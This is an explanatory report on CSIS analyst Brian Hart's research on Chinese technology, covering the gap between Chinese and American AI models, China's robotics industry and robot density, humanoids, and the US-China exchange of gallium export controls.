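# Brian Hart on China's AI development and technology ambitions

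## Who is Brian Hart, and how much of the work is about AI?

Brian Hart studies China at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, as a fellow and deputy director of its China Power Project. Hart has a bachelor's degree in politics and international affairs from Wake Forest University, a master's in China studies and international economics from the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, and a graduate certificate in China studies from the Hopkins-Nanjing Center. Hart previously did research at the Project 2049 Institute, Trivium China, Wake Forest and another CSIS programme, the Freeman Chair in China Studies. CSIS lists Hart's subjects as Chinese foreign and security policy, the Chinese military and arms industry, Taiwan, US-China relations and, last, Chinese technology policy, but does not name AI.

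AI comes into Hart's work through the wider contest between Washington and Beijing over technology. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls, which ban certain sales abroad or require a licence for them, to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Beijing is pursuing self-reliance, which means making key technologies at home so that foreign governments cannot cut off the supply. Its AI effort has talent, money and computing infrastructure, but limited access to advanced chips holds it back, according to MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, is a constant subject of Hart's work and buys the same technologies.

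### Methods and output

The China Power Project aims to measure Chinese power with public data. Its staff publish features on the ChinaPower website that answer questions about China's strength with charts and commentary, and they run a podcast of the same name. On its *China Power Project* page, CSIS sorts the subjects into five areas: military, economic, social, technology, and international image and engagement. Many of the sources are Chinese, such as five-year plans, leaders' speeches and the writings of PLA officers.

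Hart also helps to lead Hidden Reach, a CSIS initiative that studies China's influence abroad through satellite images and open data. CSIS's *Hidden Reach* page emphasizes what Beijing's official account leaves out. In the podcast episode *Shedding Light on China's Hidden Reach*, also from CSIS, Hart and his regular co-author Matthew Funaiole gave the examples of civilian research ships that gather intelligence and ground stations in South America. In a January 2026 feature on China's space diplomacy, Hart, Funaiole and Aidan Powers-Riggs treated a signed technical agreement as a useful signal and a finished ground station as evidence of a deeper commitment, because governments sign such agreements easily. The three then looked for the stations in commercial satellite images, published by CSIS, of Egypt, Ethiopia and other African countries.

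Satellite images can show a shipyard, an antenna, a runway or a data centre, but they cannot show what the computers inside a data centre are training. That may be part of the reason Hart publishes so little about AI software.

Little of Hart's recent work appears to be about AI. The ten latest items on Hart's CSIS page run from May to October 2026, and none has AI in its title. Two are events, one of them about Japan as a maritime power. Two concern trade chokepoints in the South China Sea, and two concern possible Chinese intelligence sites in Cuba. The rest are a feature on a new aircraft carrier, another on China's base in Djibouti, a *Foreign Affairs* essay with Caitlin Welsh titled "China's Hunger Games", and a podcast on gallium, a metal refined almost entirely in China and used in chips for radar, communications and power electronics. The seven most recent news stories that cite Hart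 cover similar subjects: Taiwan, Chinese weapons for Iran, American munitions stocks, the Trump-Xi summit and the PLA's leadership problems.

This evidence is limited because it relies on titles and covers only six months. Gallium is relevant to chips, though not mainly to those that train AI models. Hart has also worked on a feature about robots and written articles for the Jamestown Foundation on Beijing's plans for technology and the army, and AI has a larger place in that work. Still, AI appears to be a side interest, which Hart approaches through hardware, materials and the military.

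### The quantum feature

*Is China a Leader in Quantum Technologies?*, a feature from CSIS's ChinaPower, best shows how Hart handles a technology that is hard to photograph. Hart is the first author, and the data run to August 2023. He and his five co-authors found that China led the world in quantum communication, which uses the quantum states of particles to send information very securely. China trailed the United States in quantum computing but was advancing quickly, and it had shown no world-leading result in quantum sensing.

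The paper uses official and military texts to establish China's ambitions in quantum technology. The 2021 Five-Year Plan listed the technology among seven priority fields, and a colonel at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences called it a "bolting dark horse" that would change how armies win. The paper then compares these ambitions with results, using patent and publication data. China's patent office received 1,554 applications in quantum communication between 2010 and 2022, nearly twice as many as the American office. In quantum computing it received just over 900, fewer than half the American number. The measure for publications is the h-index, the largest number h such that h papers have each been cited at least h times. For 2018 to 2022, China scored 48 in quantum communication to the United States' 43, and 52 in quantum computing to the United States' 91.

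All of these measures have flaws, as the authors acknowledged. Critics say that Chinese applicants inflate the patent count by filing small variations on existing inventions. China looked much weaker in international patents, which take more effort to obtain and so tend to cover better work. Alibaba was the only Chinese company among the top twenty holders of those patents in quantum computing. A count of filings at one country's patent office also includes foreigners who want protection there, so it doesn't directly measure what that country invents. The funding estimates are uncertain too. McKinsey, a consultancy, estimated that the Chinese government had announced $15.3 billion in funding, more than four times the American figure of $3.7 billion. But the authors also reported a competing estimate of $4 billion to $17 billion, and at the low end of that range China's advantage almost disappears.

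Several kinds of evidence support the conclusion about communication, but the claim about state spending could be badly wrong. AI comes up mostly in passing, chiefly because Beijing said in its 2017 AI plan that it hoped quantum computers would improve machine learning.

### DeepSeek and language models

Hart appears to have published nothing on DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory whose R1 model upset American assumptions about the AI race in January 2025, or on any other Chinese language model. The closest he has come is a September 2025 interview, in which he and Henrietta Levin, host of the CSIS podcast *Pekingology*, talked to Dan Wang about *Breakneck*, Wang's book on China as an "engineering state". In the episode, *China's Quest to Engineer the Future* (2025), Wang argued that technology consists of tools, written instructions such as patents, and above all process knowledge, the practical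 experience that workers carry from one job to the next. For example, someone might assemble Apple phones in Shenzhen one year and Huawei phones the next, then start a battery company.

The hosts asked how Chinese online commerce had flourished under a Party that prefers heavy industry. Wang, not Hart, answered that private entrepreneurs often succeed where the state isn't paying attention. His example was DeepSeek, which a hedge fund in Hangzhou, far from Beijing, had produced. He said officials tried to build ties with it only afterwards.

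Recordings of the project's annual conference, "China's Power: Up for Debate", could contain an unreported remark by Hart. CSIS's *China's Power* (2025) covers the February 11, 2025 conference, which had four debates and took place three weeks after DeepSeek released R1. Hart's CSIS page also lists the October 28, 2026 conference.

Gregory Allen, not Brian Hart, wrote the CSIS work on DeepSeek that people are most likely to know. In *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published on March 7, 2025, Allen, then director of the Wadhwani AI Center at CSIS, concluded that DeepSeek's technical advances were real and had produced models broadly comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024. He argued that flaws in the first export controls partly explained this success. He also argued that controls could still slow China, though not stop it, if Washington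 prevented large-scale chip smuggling and kept Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC from supplying a workable alternative to Nvidia's chips.

Readers can easily mistake such a view for that of the whole institution. *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have 'narrowed' AI gap with U.S* (Lim, 2025), published in *Fortune*, reported Allen's findings, including the judgement that an American lead of more than "a year or two" was unrealistic, under a headline that credited them to the "CSIS think tank". But CSIS takes no policy positions, as Allen told Congress, and the views in that testimony were Allen's own. Hart also works at CSIS, but that is not evidence of Hart's opinion of DeepSeek.

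### How far behind the Chinese models are

Allen put the lag at a "year or two" at most, and in the second half of 2026 the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by months. On July 16 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model (one that anyone may download and run), with 2.7 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reported that Moonshot claimed K3 performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5, at that time the most advanced model widely available, but wrote in its own voice only that the gap had shrunk further. The Wire China's *The Moonshot Moment* (2026) made a slightly weaker claim than Moonshot's, that K3 approached the leading models on several popular benchmarks. Neither outlet gave the lag in months, but if K3 is anywhere near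 that close to the best model on sale, it can hardly be years behind. The comparison leaves out any models that American laboratories have built but not released.

*Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026), a Brookings podcast summary, gives a different figure, crediting Chinese models with 90% of the capabilities of an American one at lower prices. That number is hard to use because capability has no agreed unit, and the missing 10% might be trivial or might include the tasks customers pay most for. The summary also mentions a complaint from American companies about distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's outputs. If much of China's progress depends on distilling American models, Chinese laboratories would find it harder to pull ahead than to keep up.

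Computing power is a clearer weakness. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers. A company can be months behind in model quality and much further behind in the number of people it can serve. Opening the model is one way around this problem, since other firms can then run it on their own machines.

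### Whether the gap is the right thing to measure

All of this assumes that the country with the best model is winning. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who wrote *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, disputed that assumption on the ChinaPower podcast of March 27, 2025. The host was probably Bonny Lin. CSIS's *ChinaPower* page lists her as the series host, but the notes to this episode don't name the host, and others sometimes host, as Hart did with Wang.

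CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (2025) summarises Ding's argument that a technology brings economic benefit when ordinary firms across many sectors adopt it, a process Ding calls diffusion. An invention does little for national power while it stays in one leading firm. Adoption takes people who can fit the technology to a particular factory or office, so a broad base of competent engineers matters more than a few brilliant laboratories. Ding judged that China put innovation first and neglected broad technical education, while the United States had more training institutions that met a basic standard of quality. Ding therefore considered the United States better placed, even if a Chinese laboratory produced the next breakthrough.

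Ding's policy advice follows from this and is in tension with Allen's. Ding wanted Washington to concentrate on "running fast" instead of restricting China's access to technology, and to focus on training more AI engineers at more places and helping small and medium-sized firms use AI. Allen saw a continuing role for export controls. Both could be right about the facts, because controls mainly affect who can build and run the strongest models, which Ding thinks matters less than who can use them.

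One part of Ding's case is now weaker, because it has become harder to describe Beijing as interested only in invention. Five months after the episode, Beijing published its AI+ initiative, a framework for spreading AI through industry, commerce and government as deeply and quickly as possible. Plans for single sectors such as energy and transport followed. Trivium China's *China's AI+ Initiative* treats diffusion as the purpose of the policy. Ding's point about skills still holds, since a plan for AI in power stations does not produce the engineers to carry it out. Ding was still making the general argument in December 2025, on Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025).

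The answer depends on why firms fail to adopt AI. If they lack skilled staff, Ding's comparison of training institutions is the most relevant. If they are put off by price or by dependence on a foreign supplier, cheap models that anyone can download and modify should spread quickly, and China has been the main source of those. The podcast returned to this topic in CSIS's *China's Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Open AI Strategy* (July 30, 2026), in which Lin interviewed the policy analyst Ngor Luong about the global spread of Chinese open models. China's advantage may not last. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects that China's most powerful models will not remain freely downloadable.

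## How strong is China in robots and the AI that runs them?

Of Hart's work, the research on robots is the closest to AI. In *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?*, a ChinaPower feature dated February 12, Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues (2026) assessed China on three measures: how many robots its factories install, how many of those robots Chinese firms supply, and how much new technology the firms develop. They concluded that China is far ahead in installing robots and has caught up quickly in making them, but that its position in the most advanced technology is less certain. Hart is the third of the six authors, and it is unclear which passages Hart wrote.

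Most of these machines look nothing like people. Industrial robots cut, weld, assemble or carry parts in factories, and each usually does one narrow task very quickly and precisely.

### Who buys the robots and who makes them

China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than every other country combined, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body in Frankfurt. Its lead grew in 2025, when it installed 354,000, or 59% of the world total, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026. The United States came second with almost 38,500.

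A decade ago China imported nearly three quarters of the robots it needed, and by 2024 Chinese firms supplied 57%. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* puts the Chinese share at only 30% in 2020, and IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) reports a rise from 47% to 57% in 2024 alone. The six authors write that China "produces" 57% of its robots domestically, which isn't quite right, because the IFR counts by the supplier's nationality and foreign companies also make robots in China.

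Chinese suppliers' share also varies widely by industry. Carmakers installed about 55,000 robots in 2024, and Chinese firms supplied 31% of them, or about 17,000. Electronics firms installed 83,000, of which Chinese firms supplied 59%, or about 49,000. If the average of 57% holds for all 295,000 installations, Chinese firms supplied about 168,000 in total. They would then have supplied about 102,000 of the 157,000 robots installed in all other industries, or about 65%.

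Grant-Chapman and colleagues see an early Chinese lead in robots for food and clothing factories. Japanese and European companies have long sold robots to car plants, so a Chinese newcomer has to take customers away from them. Food and clothing factories began to automate later, and Chinese suppliers face almost no foreign competition. They have 80% of the food and drink market and reportedly all of the textile market. Grant-Chapman and colleagues take this as a sign that Chinese firms are entering new markets through innovation and may benefit from arriving first.

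The IFR's figures allow a finer breakdown, which makes this argument look weaker. (The IFR puts carmakers at 57,200 robots, not 55,000, but this hardly changes the result.)

| Industry, 2024 | Robots installed | Chinese share | Chinese robots (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 57,200 | 31% | 18,000 |
| Electronics | 83,000 | 59% | 49,000 |
| Metal and machinery | 54,600 | 90% | 49,000 |
| Food and drink | 8,900 | 80% | 7,000 |
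| Textiles and clothing | 5,700 | 100% | 6,000 |
| Everything else (by subtraction) | 85,600 | 46% | 39,000 |
| All industries | 295,000 | 57% | 168,000 |

Food and textiles account for only about 13,000 Chinese robots. Nearly half of the Chinese robots outside cars and electronics went to metal and machinery firms, which are already among China's three largest groups of robot buyers. Some of these firms may be small workshops buying their first robot, but it is hard to call the whole industry a new market. China also installed 95% of the robots that the textile industry bought worldwide, so Chinese suppliers have had little chance to compete for textile customers elsewhere.

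The authors also warn that the numbers may be too high. Chinese companies can exaggerate their robot purchases to collect subsidies, and robot start-ups like to advertise large orders. The credits in IFR's *World Robotics 2025* (2025) show that the IFR relies on reports from suppliers and national associations, including China's, so it cannot fully correct for this exaggeration.

Official Chinese statistics are higher still. The National Bureau of Statistics counted nearly 370,000 industrial robots produced in the first half of 2025, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese factories keep robot roll out despite global decline*. That is more than the IFR's count of robots installed in China in the whole year. Exports, foreign-owned plants, unsold stock and a wider definition of a robot could all contribute to the gap, so it doesn't prove that the official figures are inflated.

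The authors consider foreign sales the real test of Chinese robots because competition is more even abroad. China's share of world industrial robot exports rose from 5.9% in 2020 to 16.7% in 2024, which is fast growth but still far from dominance.

Chinese suppliers' share of their home market for industrial robots fell from 57% in 2024 to 55% in 2025. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reported that installations by foreign suppliers rose 27%, against 15% for Chinese ones. Foreign suppliers probably regained some share within individual industries, although one year is too short to call it a trend. If Chinese suppliers had kept their 2024 share in cars, electronics, metal and the remainder, their overall share would have risen to about 58%. Carmakers, who mostly buy foreign robots, installed 38% more than the year before, but metal and machinery firms,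 who mostly buy Chinese ones, installed 44% more.

### State support and commercial demand

Beijing has promoted robots since at least 2014. Its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, named robotics among ten priority technologies. According to Cheung's testimony to a US congressional commission, *The PRC's Robotics Industry*, the plan called for breakthroughs in motors, reducers (the gears that turn a motor's speed into force), sensors and control systems because China depended on foreign suppliers for them. In 2021 Beijing issued a five-year plan for robotics, and in 2023 a "Robot+" plan to spread the use of robots. Grant-Chapman and colleagues judged that the industry had met or exceeded most of its targets for 2025. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, goes further by directing AI research towards physical uses.

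Reuters reported more than $20 billion in grants, loans, tax credits and state venture capital for robotics in late 2024 and early 2025. In March 2025 Beijing announced a guidance fund, a state fund meant to draw in private investment, which aims to put $137 billion into AI and robotics start-ups over 20 years. That averages only about $7 billion a year, which robotics has to share with the rest of AI.

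Cities provide much of the support. Beijing and Guangzhou each set up a fund of about $1.4 billion for robot researchers and designers. In 2014, Guangzhou began paying 20% of the price of robots from local manufacturers, and Tianjin later gave discounts to first-time buyers of locally made robots. State companies also buy robots. In 2025, China Mobile, a state telecommunications company, ordered $17 million worth of humanoids from Unitree, AgiBot and others. China Mobile is also an investor in Unitree, so its order is weak evidence that humanoids are worth their price.

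Another policy is to pool training data. Language models can learn from text on the internet, but there is no comparable store of recordings of how to grip, lift and walk, so a national humanoid robot centre encourages companies to share some of their own data.

Even so, the authors consider commercial forces "arguably even more important" than policy. They name five:

- Robot makers can get motors, sensors and batteries nearby. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the materials for a robot arm cost less than half as much in China as in the United States.
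- China's factories are large enough to spread the cost of a robot over huge production runs, and an ageing workforce and rising wages make automation more attractive.
- Many Chinese technology companies make their own components and can use their own robots. Huawei and Xiaomi, for example, are developing humanoids for their factories.
- China is strong in AI research, and engineers move from there into robotics.
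- Robots already at work collect data for training the next ones.

In September 2026, the IFR's president, Jane Heffner, instead attributed China's success to its national robotics strategy. Neither she nor the six authors offered a test to separate the two causes, which overlap because the state helped build the manufacturing sector that now buys the robots.

In 2025, however, foreign robot makers' sales in China grew faster than Chinese makers' sales, even though several cities subsidise local robots. This suggests that many buyers want automation regardless of subsidies, which supports the authors' view of demand. But policy may well have contributed more to supply than they acknowledge, especially for humanoids, which have few ordinary customers yet.

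### What cheap Chinese robots would change

Grant-Chapman and colleagues expect four geopolitical effects. The most immediate is that Chinese manufacturing becomes even more competitive. They cite a Chang'An car factory in Chongqing, where more than 2,000 robots and autonomous vehicles help build a car every minute at 20% below the usual cost. Automation also lets China keep low-value industries such as textiles and furniture, which economists expected to move to poorer countries as Chinese wages rose.

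As Chinese suppliers expand abroad, other countries may also come to depend on their robots. A factory that buys a robot will often use the maker's software and maintenance as well, which makes it harder to switch suppliers later.

Developing economies could miss out on the jobs and skills they have traditionally gained when foreign manufacturers built plants there. A Chinese company could instead open a "dark factory", one so automated that it could in theory run with the lights off. It would employ few local people, and most of the profit would stay in China. The authors think this is still several years away, and they doubt that most host governments would have the bargaining power to demand better terms.

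The last effect is on American plans to revive manufacturing. None of the world's ten largest industrial robot companies is based in the United States, which imports most of its industrial robots from Japan and Germany. The paper considers three options. Chinese robots would be cheapest, but they raise worries about cybersecurity and intellectual property and may face tariffs. Building up an American industry would take too long to help much in the short term. The paper therefore recommends working more closely with Japanese and European robot makers, who have the commercial experience that the research-heavy American sector lacks.

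This is sensible advice, but there are two complications. The first is that the Chinese company Midea acquired KUKA, one of Germany's best-known robot makers, in 2016, as The Wire China's *Why Washington Needs a Robotics Strategy* (2026) noted. The second is that Japanese and European companies need Chinese customers. Foreign suppliers installed roughly 159,000 robots in China in 2025, about four times as many as all suppliers installed in the United States. Japanese and European companies would probably welcome American partnerships, but they have a strong reason to refuse any that would lose them business in China.

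### Does China really use more robots per worker?

China has 470 industrial robots per 10,000 factory workers and the United States only 295, according to a feature that uses the comparison to show how far the United States has fallen behind. But earlier, the same feature gives China's figure as 166. If 166 is right, the United States is ahead.

The IFR defines robot density as the number of industrial robots in operation per 10,000 manufacturing employees. The figures of 470 and 295 are for 2023 and come from IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024). The lower Chinese figure, 166, is for 2024 and comes from IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*, which uses new employment data from China's statistics bureau. It ranks China 22nd in the world and the United States eighth, with a density of 307.

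The density fell because the IFR had been dividing by far too few workers, not because the number of robots fell. ameliakmichael had worked this out before the revision in a Substack post, *China’s Robot Density is Overstated*. China had about 1.76 million robots in 2023, and a density of 470 implies a workforce of only 37 million. That is close to an official count that covers only urban employers classed as "non-private", a category left over from the planned economy. China's 2023 census found 105 million manufacturing employees and another 18 million self-employed. Dividing by the 105 million gives a density of 167.

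The 167 figure is so close to the IFR's 166 partly by luck, since they are for different years. China had 2.03 million robots in 2024, so a density of 166 implies about 122 million workers, which suggests that the IFR now uses a definition that includes the self-employed, or one close to it. The United States is well ahead under either definition.

The Substack post dates the IFR's revision to April 8, 2026, two months after the date on the ChinaPower feature. Someone probably updated one passage of the feature and missed the other.

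So the gap is the reverse of the one claimed. China leads in the total number of robots because its manufacturing workforce is also more than nine times as large as the American one. In 2025 both countries installed about 30 new robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. China's robot density is still rising faster, by about 24 robots per 10,000 workers in 2024 compared with 12 in the United States, perhaps because more of the new American robots replaced old ones.

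The feature's comparison of market size is also unreliable. It compares an American industrial robot sector worth "a few billion dollars" with a Chinese industry worth $47 billion, but the Chinese figure covers robots of all kinds.

Most of the feature's argument does not depend on robot density, because total numbers matter more for world prices and for the experience robot makers gain. But its description of the American problem needs to change, since American factories use plenty of robots for their size while American companies make few of them. Density also affects how the feature fits with Jeffrey Ding's argument about diffusion, because by this measure the United States has spread robots further through its factories than China has.

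### Humanoids and embodied AI

Innovation is the hardest of the three measures to assess. Chinese state media reported that China held more than 190,000 robotics patents in August 2024, about two thirds of the world total. The authors treat patents as only a rough proxy for innovation, and the doubts about Chinese patent counts in quantum technology apply here too.

They pay more attention to humanoids and to embodied AI, meaning AI that perceives and acts in the physical world. An ordinary industrial robot repeats programmed movements. A robot with embodied AI might run a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements, so it can in principle work with an object or in a room it has never encountered. Companies sold an estimated 16,000 humanoids in 2025, most of them Chinese.

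In many demonstrations, a person controls these robots remotely, because their bodies can do the task but their software cannot. The authors judged that China's leading firms were "years away at best from true autonomy". They also thought factories might prefer simpler and cheaper robots, though much of the software would carry over to machines with wheels or four legs.

Robots have improved quickly since then. In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, described a trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from Apptronik, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed. One model tracked the whole job while another controlled the arms and hands,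 with no human operator. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

This was a proof of concept, and Google did not disclose the number of attempts or how long the task took. A 4% failure rate is also high for a factory. At one bracket a minute, it would mean a failure about every 25 minutes.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested a wider range of tasks in simulation. The benchmarking firm had general-purpose language models control a virtual Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practiced each of ten tasks five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written during practice. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Every model could walk the robot to a goal, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in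 every attempt at playing a toy piano and using an abacus. But in 90 attempts, the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

Neither result comes from a Chinese firm's system, so neither can directly confirm or refute the authors' judgement about Chinese firms. Google's trial used an American model in an American robot, and Artificial Analysis used the shape of Unitree's robot but not its software. The results do show that the best systems elsewhere also fell well short of general autonomy in late 2026, so the judgement was reasonable when the authors made it.

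The estimate of "years" looks less certain now. In *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the robot-testing company Playground found that the leading system on its index improved more than ninefold in three months, after improving 2.4-fold in the previous year. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in those three months. Playground also found that robots remain slow and that most tasks on real robots are still unsolved.

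Playground's ranking also raises a problem for one of the commercial drivers in the feature, which argued that Chinese firms would pull ahead because their robots collect more data in real use. General language models now hold the top two places on the index, above every system designed for robots. If that continues, a lead in general AI could matter more than a lead in robot data, and the strongest general models are American. Data from real machines may still be decisive for delicate handling, where the language models did worst in the simulation.

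The Carnegie Endowment (2025) was more optimistic than Hart's team about what Chinese firms can already do. It cited UBTech, whose humanoids had worked in a real industrial setting and whose Walker S2 can change its own batteries, as evidence that leading Chinese companies can turn frontier AI into useful factory work. The battery change removes one obstacle to running a robot around the clock, but it is little evidence of how well the robot does the work.

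MERICS, a German institute that researches China, was more sceptical. It called embodied AI immature and pointed out that Chinese humanoid makers still depend on Nvidia, an American company, for the hardware and software they use to build their robots' AI.

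## Who has leverage over whom in chips and their materials?

Chinese robot makers' need for Nvidia hardware is part of China's much larger dependence on foreign companies. American companies design the best AI chips, and a few American, Japanese and Dutch companies make the machines needed to produce them. Hart has written mostly about American dependence on China. American weapons makers need gallium, and almost all new gallium comes from China.

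### How China came to control gallium

In *De-risking Gallium Supply Chains* (2023), Funaiole, Hart and Powers-Riggs traced China's near-monopoly on gallium to its aluminium industry. Refiners recover traces of gallium while processing bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and nobody mines it on its own. China's aluminium output grew from 4.2 million tonnes in 2000 to 40.2 million in 2022, and Beijing required producers to install equipment for extracting gallium. Between 2005 and 2015, China's output of raw gallium rose from 22 tonnes to 444. The glut made prices volatile, and leading producers in Britain, Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan closed. By 2022 China made 98% of the world's raw gallium.

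Gallium nitride chips tolerate higher voltages and temperatures than silicon chips because gallium nitride's bandgap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry a current, is about three times as large. They also work well at high frequencies. Together, these properties let a small radar module send a strong signal. The three authors reported that the new modules track smaller, faster and more numerous targets from nearly twice the distance. The US Navy awarded Raytheon a $3.2 billion contract to put such radars on up to 31 ships, and Northrop Grumman is developing one for the F-35 fighter. Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, the US Geological Survey's annual summary for the metal, found no effective substitute in many defence uses.

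AI processors, however, are made of silicon, like most chips. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*, a newsletter, describes gallium wafers as especially useful for analog circuits and for devices that emit or detect light. Gallium nitride also makes power supplies in data centres more efficient, so a shortage could raise their cost. But Beijing cannot stop anyone from making or running AI processors by withholding gallium. It can use the metal to hurt the United States in return for chip controls. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Combs (2025) called China's mineral controls a "materially impactful means of retaliation".

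### The exchange of controls

Chinese state media presented the first gallium controls as a direct response to American, Japanese and Dutch restrictions on chips and chipmaking machines. CSIS's mid-2025 brief *Beyond Rare Earths* covers this exchange of restrictions up to May 2025. Powers-Riggs was the first author, with Hart, Funaiole and three employees of Rovjok, a Finnish company that sells intelligence on critical minerals and supplied data for the brief.

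| Date | United States and allies | China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to July 2023 | Restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines | |
| August 2023 | | Requires licences to export gallium and germanium |
| December 2, 2024 | Washington adds 140 Chinese semiconductor firms to its trade blacklist | |
| December 3, 2024 | | Bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
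| January 2025 | | Restricts exports of gallium extraction technology |
| May 2025 | | Begins a crackdown on mineral smuggling |
| October 2025 | | Extends rare-earth controls to trade between other countries |
| November 2025 | Washington suspends a rule covering affiliates of blacklisted firms | Suspends the new rare-earth rules and the gallium ban for a year |
| November 2026 | | Extends the suspension of the gallium ban by two months |

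Beijing announced its 2024 ban one day after the American measure, which suggests that officials had prepared it in advance. The ban also covered companies in third countries, so a Japanese refiner that passed Chinese gallium to an American customer risked losing its own supply. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned in February that each new round would probably do more damage and be harder to offset.

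Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, but their governments described it differently. The White House announced that China would issue general licences, which would amount to removing every control it has imposed since 2023. China's commerce ministry suspended the 2024 ban and did not mention the 2023 licences.

Six months later, China had still shipped little gallium, according to *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, an article by Hart, Funaiole and Powers-Riggs. China's exports of unwrought gallium to all countries fell 94% in 2025 and had not recovered. After March 2025, American customs recorded only one shipment from China, of about 3 kilograms. The price outside China reached a record $1,850 a kilogram in April 2026, more than three times its level at the start of 2025, while the price inside China held steady.

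The three authors offered four possible reasons. China's commerce ministry might have a backlog of applications or worry about military uses. Beijing might want to favour Chinese makers of gallium chips, or to keep something to bargain with. They did not choose among these, but their evidence counts against a simple backlog. AXT, an American company that makes gallium arsenide wafers in China, reported that it generally received permits for customers in Asia and Europe but had none for the United States.

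The text of the ban supports the military explanation. Beijing suspended only the second clause of its 2024 order. The first clause, which bars exports to American military users or for military purposes, is still in force, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reported. American weapons makers could therefore remain cut off even if Beijing approved every civilian application. The May article doesn't discuss this clause, although the clause bears directly on the radars central to the article's argument.

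On November 24, 2026, three days before the suspension would have expired, Beijing extended it only to January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Analysts cited in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) thought the date roughly matched the timing of the wider trade truce.

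### How much damage the gallium controls did

*Beyond Rare Earths*, by Powers-Riggs, Hart and their co-authors, compares gallium prices in Rotterdam and China, checks them against Chinese customs records and draws on accounts from companies. By early 2024, gallium cost nearly twice as much outside China as inside. In May 2025, the Rotterdam price was $687 a kilogram, over 150% more than before China's export controls. Chinese producers had a surplus, partly because solar manufacturers needed less gallium, but did not export it despite the higher prices abroad. This is good evidence that the controls, rather than a shortage of gallium, were limiting supply.

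The estimates that Hart and his coauthors cite for the possible economic cost are much less reliable. In 2023 Funaiole, Hart and Powers-Riggs cited an analysis in which US Geological Survey experts estimated that a 30% disruption of gallium supply would cost the American economy $602 billion, or 2.1% of its output. The 2025 brief cited a newer study from the same agency, which put the cost of a complete Chinese embargo at $8 billion. A total embargo should not cost one seventy-fifth as much as a partial disruption, so the two studies must rest on very different assumptions. The agency has also estimated that a ban on both gallium and germanium would cost $3.4 billion. The smaller figures are easier to believe, because China has since imposed the ban and the American economy has not shrunk by anything like 2%. At the average import price, the gallium that American companies reported using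 in 2025 was worth only about $11 million.

As early as July 2023, Alexander Holderness and three colleagues at CSIS suggested in *Understanding China’s Gallium Sanctions* that the controls might be "mostly symbolic", a phrase that *Innovation Lightbulb* repeated later that month. They pointed out that China accounted for only 29% of world gallium exports in 2021, that Japan could refine and recycle the metal, and that Germany and Australia could reopen old plants.

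The export figure was misleading because it counted refined gallium that other countries had made from Chinese raw material. *Innovation Lightbulb* itself reported that Germany bought more than 55% of its raw gallium from China. The old plants also did not reopen in time. Schnebele estimated that China produced 900 tonnes of raw gallium in 2025, Russia 6 and Japan 3. There are now plans to restart the German plant by 2027.

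Holderness and colleagues were closer to the truth about access. They expected costs to rise but doubted that China could cut the United States off completely, and so far it hasn't. American companies used 17.8 tonnes in 2023, 18.7 tonnes in 2024 and an estimated 19 tonnes in 2025, the year of the ban, according to Schnebele. In *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals*, Kumar and Kotasthane (2026) concluded from similar data that Beijing had failed to gain lasting leverage. Prices rose sharply, but American buyers found other suppliers and kept their factories running.

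Steady consumption figures understate the damage. American imports of gallium arsenide wafers fell from 424 tonnes in 2022 to 110 tonnes in 2025, although most of the fall came in 2023, before the ban, and domestic wafer makers replaced some of the loss. The 2025 brief estimated that Americans use up to 200 tonnes of gallium a year, counting the metal inside imported wafers, magnets and LEDs, so the official figure may miss most of the exposure. The substitute suppliers also rely largely on scrap from chip factories, much of which began as Chinese gallium. American users held only 3.4 tonnes of gallium in stock at the end of 2025, about nine weeks' supply.

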